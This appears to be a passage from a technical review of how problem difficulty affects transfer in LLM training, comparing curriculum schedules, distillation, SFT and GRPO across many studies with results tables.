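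This will often happen, since a model that already does well on easy questions has little loss left on them and probably a small gradient. The ratio can therefore exaggerate hard-to-easy transfer for the same reason that SGR becomes unreliable when hard training barely helps. Because of the symmetry, a single plain gradient step also can't help in one direction and harm in the other. Where Kordi and colleagues found such a pattern, it must have come from many steps adding up, from the optimiser (which rescales each weight's update), or from the difference between loss and accuracy.

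Ding and Ye trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Sudoku, on synthetic grade-school maths like Liu's, and on a programming set called KodCode. They ranked these by the number of blank cells, the number of reasoning steps, and the pass rate of a GPT model. They compared three fixed schedules with the same training budget:

- Curriculum goes through the tiers from easy to hard.
- Random draws from all tiers throughout.
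- Mix follows the curriculum but replaces half of each stage with random examples.

One method re-estimates Relative Transfer every 25 steps, using eight examples per difficulty tier. If training on the current tier helps the earlier tiers a lot, the method continues to train mostly on the current tier. Otherwise, it returns to the earlier tiers and trains most on those that gain least. It also adds some harder examples when transfer to a harder tier is very strong.

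| Task | Test problems | Curriculum | Random | Mix | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 1,000 | 20.5% | 16.4% | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Synthetic maths | 200 | 35.0% | 35.3% | 39.0% | 42.8% |
| KodCode | 200 | 58.0% | 60.7% | 58.2% | 61.9% |

The best fixed schedule was different for each task. Curriculum did best on Sudoku, the task with strong hard-to-easy transfer, and worst on KodCode, where that transfer was weak.

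The adaptive method's lead is small relative to the size of the tests. On KodCode it is two or three problems out of 200. The results on larger models are more convincing, because the method beat the best fixed schedule on both Sudoku and synthetic maths for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, by 1.8 to 5.9 points on Sudoku and 2.1 to 20.8 on maths. The 20.8-point gain, for the Llama model, is so much larger than the others that the experiment would be worth repeating.

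### Single tiers against mixtures

All of these schedules use every tier, so they don't show whether one tier alone could do better. In earlier SFT experiments, mixtures usually performed well. Yang and colleagues got their best consistency from a mix of 80% hard problems and 20% easy ones. Ding and colleagues' baseline model, trained on mixed difficulties, was competitive at most difficulties, though the model trained at the matching difficulty tended to beat it.

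A newer training method gives a cleaner comparison. In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes an answer and a teacher model scores every token of it:

token score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.3, the score is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student gave it 0.4, the score is about −1.39, and training makes it less likely. The method needs neither a correct answer to the problem nor a teacher that can solve it.

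Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, tested whether problem difficulty matters for this kind of training. They had the teacher attempt each problem in Big-Math, a large and varied collection, four times. They built three training sets of 25,000 problems: ones the teacher always solved, ones it never solved, and a random sample. For every pair of teacher and student, students trained on the three sets had nearly identical average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

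They also filtered problems by the student's own success, keeping only those it solved on all four attempts, only those it never solved, or all except those it always solved. The first two filters made almost no difference. Dropping only the problems the student always solved raised the average slightly, from 41.4% to 42.0% for a 1.5B student and from 52.4% to 52.8% for a 7B student.

To test a wider gap, Li and colleagues trained students on about 8,000 grade-school problems from GSM8K, about 8,000 of the hardest problems in DeepMath-103K (rated above 8 on a scale from 1 to 9), or a random sample of 8,000 problems from Big-Math. The GSM8K and DeepMath students finished less than two points apart. Both groups gained more than 80% as much as the students trained on the Big-Math sample, but generally finished behind them.

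Li and colleagues suggest that covering a range of difficulties still helps. Their other experiment makes this doubtful, because within Big-Math the problems the teacher always solved, the ones it never solved and the random sample were equally useful. Big-Math also varies more in topic and style than GSM8K, so the mixture may have worked better because it contained more kinds of mathematics rather than more levels of difficulty.

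Difficulty probably matters less in distillation than in other methods, because the teacher corrects every token. Teachers could pass on mathematical skill through programming or science prompts, mainly when the teacher and student came from the same original model. This helps with training small models from large ones, but is less useful for scalable oversight, where nobody has a teacher better than the student.

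Some evidence goes against training on the whole range of difficulty. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5B model on problems with five levels of difficulty. Training on levels 1 to 3 gave 29.0% accuracy on level 4 problems, which was better than training on all five levels. A random sample of all five levels, cut to the size of the easy set, did even worse than the full set, so the easy set's advantage didn't come from its smaller size. Leaving out the hard problems also cut the number of training steps by more than half.

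Liu and colleagues found something similar with SFT. Removing the 10% of problems with the longest solutions raised accuracy on Math500 when the training set was small and lowered it when the set was large. Removing the 10% with the shortest solutions helped little when the set was small but raised accuracy when it was large.

In both experiments, the better training set was still a mixture that left out only the problems that were too hard for the model and the amount of data, or those that had become too easy to teach it anything. A single tier has beaten a random mixture mainly in GRPO experiments, such as those of Pikus and colleagues with the hardest tenth of GSM8K. Even if one tier is best for a given model and amount of data, finding it takes many training runs. Liu and colleagues needed 56 per model to map the peak, and they describe finding it efficiently in practice as an open problem.

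## Does reinforcement learning transfer across difficulty better than imitation?

The conflicting studies also used different training methods. Kordi and colleagues and Ding and colleagues used SFT and found that transfer faded with distance. Pikus and colleagues and Xi and colleagues used GRPO and found that training on hard problems transferred widely. In the MATH experiments of Sun and colleagues, RL on easy problems beat imitation. This suggests that imitation, unlike RL, limits a model to the difficulty it trained on. However, Hase and colleagues found strong easy-to-hard transfer in 2024 without RL, so the pattern doesn't hold in every study.

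### What each method changes in the model

SFT trains on every token of the supplied answer. If the model gives a token probability p, training raises its raw score for that token in proportion to 1 − p, so a token it gave 1% probability gets about ten times the push of one it gave 90%. SFT therefore changes a model most where the supplied answer is least like what the model would write, whether the answer uses a better method or just a different layout.

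A model trained by imitation can closely fit the wording of its training data. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate correct moves in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The moves were always named up, down, left and right. The model solved 98% of puzzles of the same difficulty. When the prompt renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4, it solved none, because it kept using the old names. When the game displayed the new names but accepted only the old ones, it solved 93%.

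Training with randomly chosen move names mostly removed the model's fixation on wording, and success with numbered moves rose to 89%. But it didn't help with harder puzzles. On a larger grid with two boxes, the model's success rate was 19% with fixed names and 9% with varied ones, so something other than wording stopped it from solving harder puzzles.

GRPO trains a model on its own answers, so it mostly changes how often the model uses methods it already has. That should make sudden changes of style or length less likely, though they still happen, as when the model trained on a single geometry problem learned to answer without showing its working. But with GRPO, a model learns little or nothing from problems it never solves. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) describes several attempts to get around this limitation, including combinations of SFT and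 RL.

This limitation may also help RL generalize. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that RL filters its training data by skipping the hard examples that do the most damage in SFT. They tested this on models that take images as well as text. They had each model attempt every training example eight times, and classed an example as easy if all attempts succeeded, hard if none did, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on equal amounts of each.

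The table shows the change in accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points, after training to name the objects in ordinary photographs.

| Training examples | Ordinary photographs | Artistic renditions | Unusually misleading photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +1.0 | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Medium | +7.3 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Hard | +7.1 | −14.1 | −6.2 |

Hard examples helped on images like the training images but did a lot of harm on other images. They also produced the largest weight updates. Lu and colleagues trained the same model on the full datasets for image naming and for locating objects in images. Its average accuracy on unfamiliar test sets was 57.6% after SFT and 59.5% after GRPO, while SFT without the hard examples reached 62.1%. For these tasks, the choice of examples explained RL's advantage better than the learning method did.

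These test sets contain unfamiliar images and descriptions, not harder ones, so they don't measure transfer between difficulty tiers. The result would fit Kordi and colleagues' finding that SFT on hard BBH questions hurt performance on easy ones. It doesn't explain the failures they saw on hard questions after SFT on easy ones, since SFT on easy examples did almost no harm in the image experiments.

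### Answers with and without reasoning

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, from February 2026, directly compares imitation and RL on harder planning tasks. In each task, the model is given a list of steps, their durations and which steps must come before others, and it has to find the shortest total time. For example, a salad takes 30 minutes to prepare, the dressing takes 10, and combining them takes 5. The first two steps can overlap, so the answer is 35 minutes.

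The researchers measured a task's complexity by counting the steps and the links between them. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on 802 tasks with a complexity of 14 or less, and tested them on tasks that went beyond that. They compared four methods:

- Plain SFT on the question and the final answer, with no reasoning in between.
- Distillation, which is SFT on correct reasoning written by a 32-billion-weight teacher model.
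- STaR, which is repeated SFT on the model's own correct reasoning, with hints for tasks it couldn't solve.
- GRPO, with 16 attempts per task.

Every method except plain SFT improved performance on the harder tasks, and GRPO improved it most. The researchers plotted these results without giving the numbers, so the size of GRPO's lead is hard to judge. GRPO also used much more computation than the SFT methods.

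Plain SFT may have failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Even when trained on tasks of every complexity, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved only 23.6% of the test tasks after plain SFT and 24.4% after twice as many passes through the data, compared with 69.8% after GRPO. The model may have learned too little from plain SFT to have much to transfer. STaR and distillation are also forms of imitation, and both helped on harder tasks, so the results show a clearer difference between training with and without reasoning than between RL and imitation.

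Lin and colleagues found the same split in 2025. Besides Sokoban, they used a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They trained on the simplest version of each game and tested on harder ones. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Test | SFT on answers only | SFT on written reasoning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, training difficulty | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| Sokoban, larger grid | 64% | 53% | 34% |
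| Sokoban, two boxes | 35% | 57% | 36% |
| Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | 19% | 28% | 10% |
| Cards, training difficulty | 61% | 95% | 93% |
| Cards, larger numbers | 2% | 80% | 69% |
| Cards, five cards | 0% | 26% | 22% |

In the card game, the model trained on answers alone solved 61% of ordinary hands and almost none of the harder ones. Both methods that used reasoning transferred well to larger numbers. Across Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SFT on written reasoning beat GRPO on nine of the ten harder tests.

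The comparison was set up in a way that favored imitation. The written reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after RL training on the same games, so the imitating models were copying what RL had already taught a newer model. GRPO was also poorly set up in Sokoban, where a move earned full reward only if it matched the expert's move, even if another move was just as good. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 43% on the training difficulty this way. Still, the results show that SFT can transfer to harder problems when the supplied answers include the method.

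*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) more carefully separates the effect of reasoning from that of learning from the model's own current attempts, using questions about cause and effect. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights generalised better after RL than after SFT on two of three types of question. The researchers then fine-tuned the 7B model on its own correct reasoning for the same 8,000 training problems per type. This also improved its accuracy, and they concluded that both factors contributed to RL's advantage. They tested on questions of the same type as the training questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether either factor helps with harder ones.

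### Easy and hard coding rules

Naik, Baghel and colleagues (2025), in *MetaLint*, trained models to check whether code follows a rule described in the prompt. The easy rules were ones that Ruff, a conventional code-checking program, can detect automatically. Checking the hard rules requires understanding what the code is for. For example, one discourages using Python's ordinary random-choice function where security matters, so detecting a violation depends on whether the program is choosing a password or shuffling a playlist.

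The training data was about 53,000 examples covering 50 easy rules, with answers from Ruff. After SFT, the researchers had the model answer each training question five times, scored each answer by how well the lines it flagged matched Ruff's, and paired clearly better answers with clearly worse ones. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO, which Sun and colleagues had used on MATH.

The scores below are F-scores for Qwen3-4B. An F-score combines precision, the share of the model's warnings that are correct, with recall, the share of violations it finds. The hard test had 536 examples.

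| Training | Easy rules seen in training | Unfamiliar easy rules | Hard rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 37.6 | 25.9 |
| SFT | 82.8 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 83.4 | 77.9 | 70.4 |
| None, with reasoning | 63.2 | 76.2 | 53.5 |
| SFT, with reasoning | 79.5 | 87.7 | 49.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, with reasoning | 85.3 | 88.9 | 64.7 |

Without reasoning, SFT taught the model the rules in the training set but almost nothing about other easy rules. Its drop on hard rules may therefore be mostly a failure to apply new rules of any difficulty. With reasoning, SFT helped on other easy rules, and the drop on hard ones was much smaller.

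The training data also contained about three clean files for every file with a violation, which may have taught the model to report no violations. Its recall on hard rules fell from 17.2% to 8.2% after SFT, then rose to 70.4% after DPO. Some of that rise came from flagging more code, since the final model raised false alarms on 24.5% of the clean files, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4o. But its precision also rose, from 43.3% to 70.3%, so it got better at telling violations from clean code.

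The improvement came from running DPO after SFT, so it shows what preference training adds to imitation, not how the two compare as alternatives. When Naik and colleagues skipped SFT and ran DPO directly on the reasoning version, the model scored close to zero because many of the DPO training answers broke the required format and the model learned to do the same.

### What the comparisons hold fixed

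To show that RL itself transfers better, an experiment would need to give RL and imitation the same questions, the same access to reasoning and a similar amount of training, and then test both on harder questions. None of these comparisons does all of that.

| Comparison | Same training questions? | What else differed | Harder test questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning tasks | Yes | Plain SFT had no reasoning; GRPO used far more computation | Yes |
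| Lin and colleagues | Same games and difficulty | An RL-trained model wrote the reasoning; GRPO started after ten steps of SFT | Yes |
| Naik and colleagues | Yes | DPO was extra training after SFT | Yes, but also new rules |
| Causal reasoning | Yes | Main SFT runs had no reasoning to copy | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | GRPO used eight attempts per example | No, unfamiliar images and descriptions |

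The closest comparison is between STaR and GRPO, because both learn from the model's own correct reasoning on the same 802 planning tasks. Both transferred to harder tasks. GRPO did better, but that could be because of its larger training budget.

The comparison between Kordi and colleagues and Pikus and colleagues is much looser, because their models, amounts of data and tests differed as well as their methods. Still, the SFT answers to the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro were single letters, and the planning and card experiments suggest that this kind of imitation transfers worst, at least on tasks that take several steps. Hase and colleagues saw strong transfer on multiple-choice science questions with equally bare answers, so the answer format can't be the whole explanation.

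### Reinforcement learning in both directions

Xi and colleagues trained only with GRPO, so their March 2026 results can't show that RL beats imitation. But they do show how far RL transfers across difficulty. Besides WebShop, they used four text environments: answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a game (TextCraft), doing household chores (ALFWorld) and following instructions in a grid world (BabyAI). They split the tasks in each into easy and hard as they had for WebShop. These are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores out of 100:

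| Environment | Hard tasks: untrained | Hard tasks: easy-trained | Hard tasks: hard-trained | Easy tasks: untrained | Easy tasks: easy-trained | Easy tasks: hard-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 93.3 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 46.9 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 40.2 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 80.1 | 95.2 | 92.8 |

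Transfer was strong in both directions, and no score fell below the baseline. Easy training recovered 64% of the gain from hard training (the SGR) on SearchQA, 76% on TextCraft, and 93% to 94% on ALFWorld, BabyAI and WebShop. For the 3B model, SGR ranged from 81% to 118%. Hard training also did better than easy training on the easy tasks in three of these four environments.

Much of what the models learned was probably how to operate each environment, which easy tasks can teach as well as hard ones. Training on easy BabyAI tasks cut the 3B model's average from 10.8 turns per task to 4.2. The gains also mostly stayed within the environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model on all the tasks in one environment, it gained 15 to 65 points there and an average of only 3.4 points in the others. Transfer from easy to hard tasks within one environment is therefore less surprising than transfer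 from easy algebra to hard geometry.

They also tested the order of training. Across two model sizes and five environments, training on easy tasks and then hard ones gave a better overall score than the reverse order in nine of ten cases, by about two points on average. Easy-first training beat every alternative in only five of the ten, although Xi and colleagues write that it was best "in most cases". In the other five, a random mixture or a single difficulty level scored best. Easy-first training also has an unfair advantage over training on a single level, because it uses both sets of tasks.

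### When easier problems train a better model

*Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, from April 2026, seems to contradict the claim by Pikus and colleagues that the hardest examples are best. The researchers gave Qwen2.5 models of three sizes a short round of SFT, then trained them with GRPO on either GSM8K or MATH. They tested every model on 1,892 MATH problems with numerical answers.

| Model | GRPO on GSM8K | GRPO on MATH levels 1–3 | GRPO on MATH levels 1–5 |
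|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.2% |
| 1.5B | 44.6% | 39.4% | 39.0% |
| 3B | 54.1% | 50.4% | 51.2% |

The two larger models did better on competition maths after training on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) than after training on competition maths. The paper suggests that the 0.5B model is too small to benefit and needs training on the target dataset. However, the 16.3% reported for that model after GSM8K training conflicts with the paper's breakdown by subject and level. Adding up the correct answers in the breakdown gives about 24.6%, which would put GSM8K ahead at all three sizes. The same sum reproduces the published GSM8K scores for the larger models and both MATH scores for the 0.5B model, so the 16.3% is probably a mistake.

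The advantage of GSM8K can't be attributed to difficulty alone, because the training settings also differed. The GSM8K runs made two passes through the data instead of one and used a learning rate about three times higher. They also penalized near misses less than answers that were further off. If the correct answer was 40, an answer of 39 lost about 0.56 points and an answer of 80 lost 3. This let GRPO learn from a GSM8K problem even when every attempt was wrong. The benefit also varied by subject. After training on GSM8K, the 1.5B model did better on algebra at every level, but it scored 30.0% on level 3 counting and probability, compared with 41.7% after training on all of MATH.

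The two MATH training sets are easier to compare because the settings were the same. Adding levels 4 and 5 to the training data lowered scores on the full MATH test set by 2.8 points for the 0.5B model and 1.8 points for the 1.5B model, and made almost no difference for the 3B model. This trend fits the idea that GRPO needs problems that a model can sometimes solve. After training on all five levels, the 0.5B model solved 0.8% of level 5 geometry problems and the 3B model solved 7.6%. If those figures are a rough guide to pass rates, four attempts at a problem would include both right and wrong answers about 3% of the time for the 0.5B model and 27% of the time for the 3B model.

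GRPO also gives a correct answer the most weight when it is the only one in its group, which amplifies the lucky guesses that can mislead training on hard problems. When one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage is 0.75 divided by a standard deviation of 0.43, or about 1.7. When two of the four succeed, each has an advantage of 1.

Pikus and colleagues trained larger models on easier material, so their Qwen3-4B could sometimes solve even the hardest tenth of GSM8K. The 0.5B model could not solve many level 5 problems in MATH. Training on the hardest examples is a good choice for the 4B model on GSM8K but a bad one for the 0.5B model on MATH. In both cases, the useful problems are those the model solves some of the time.
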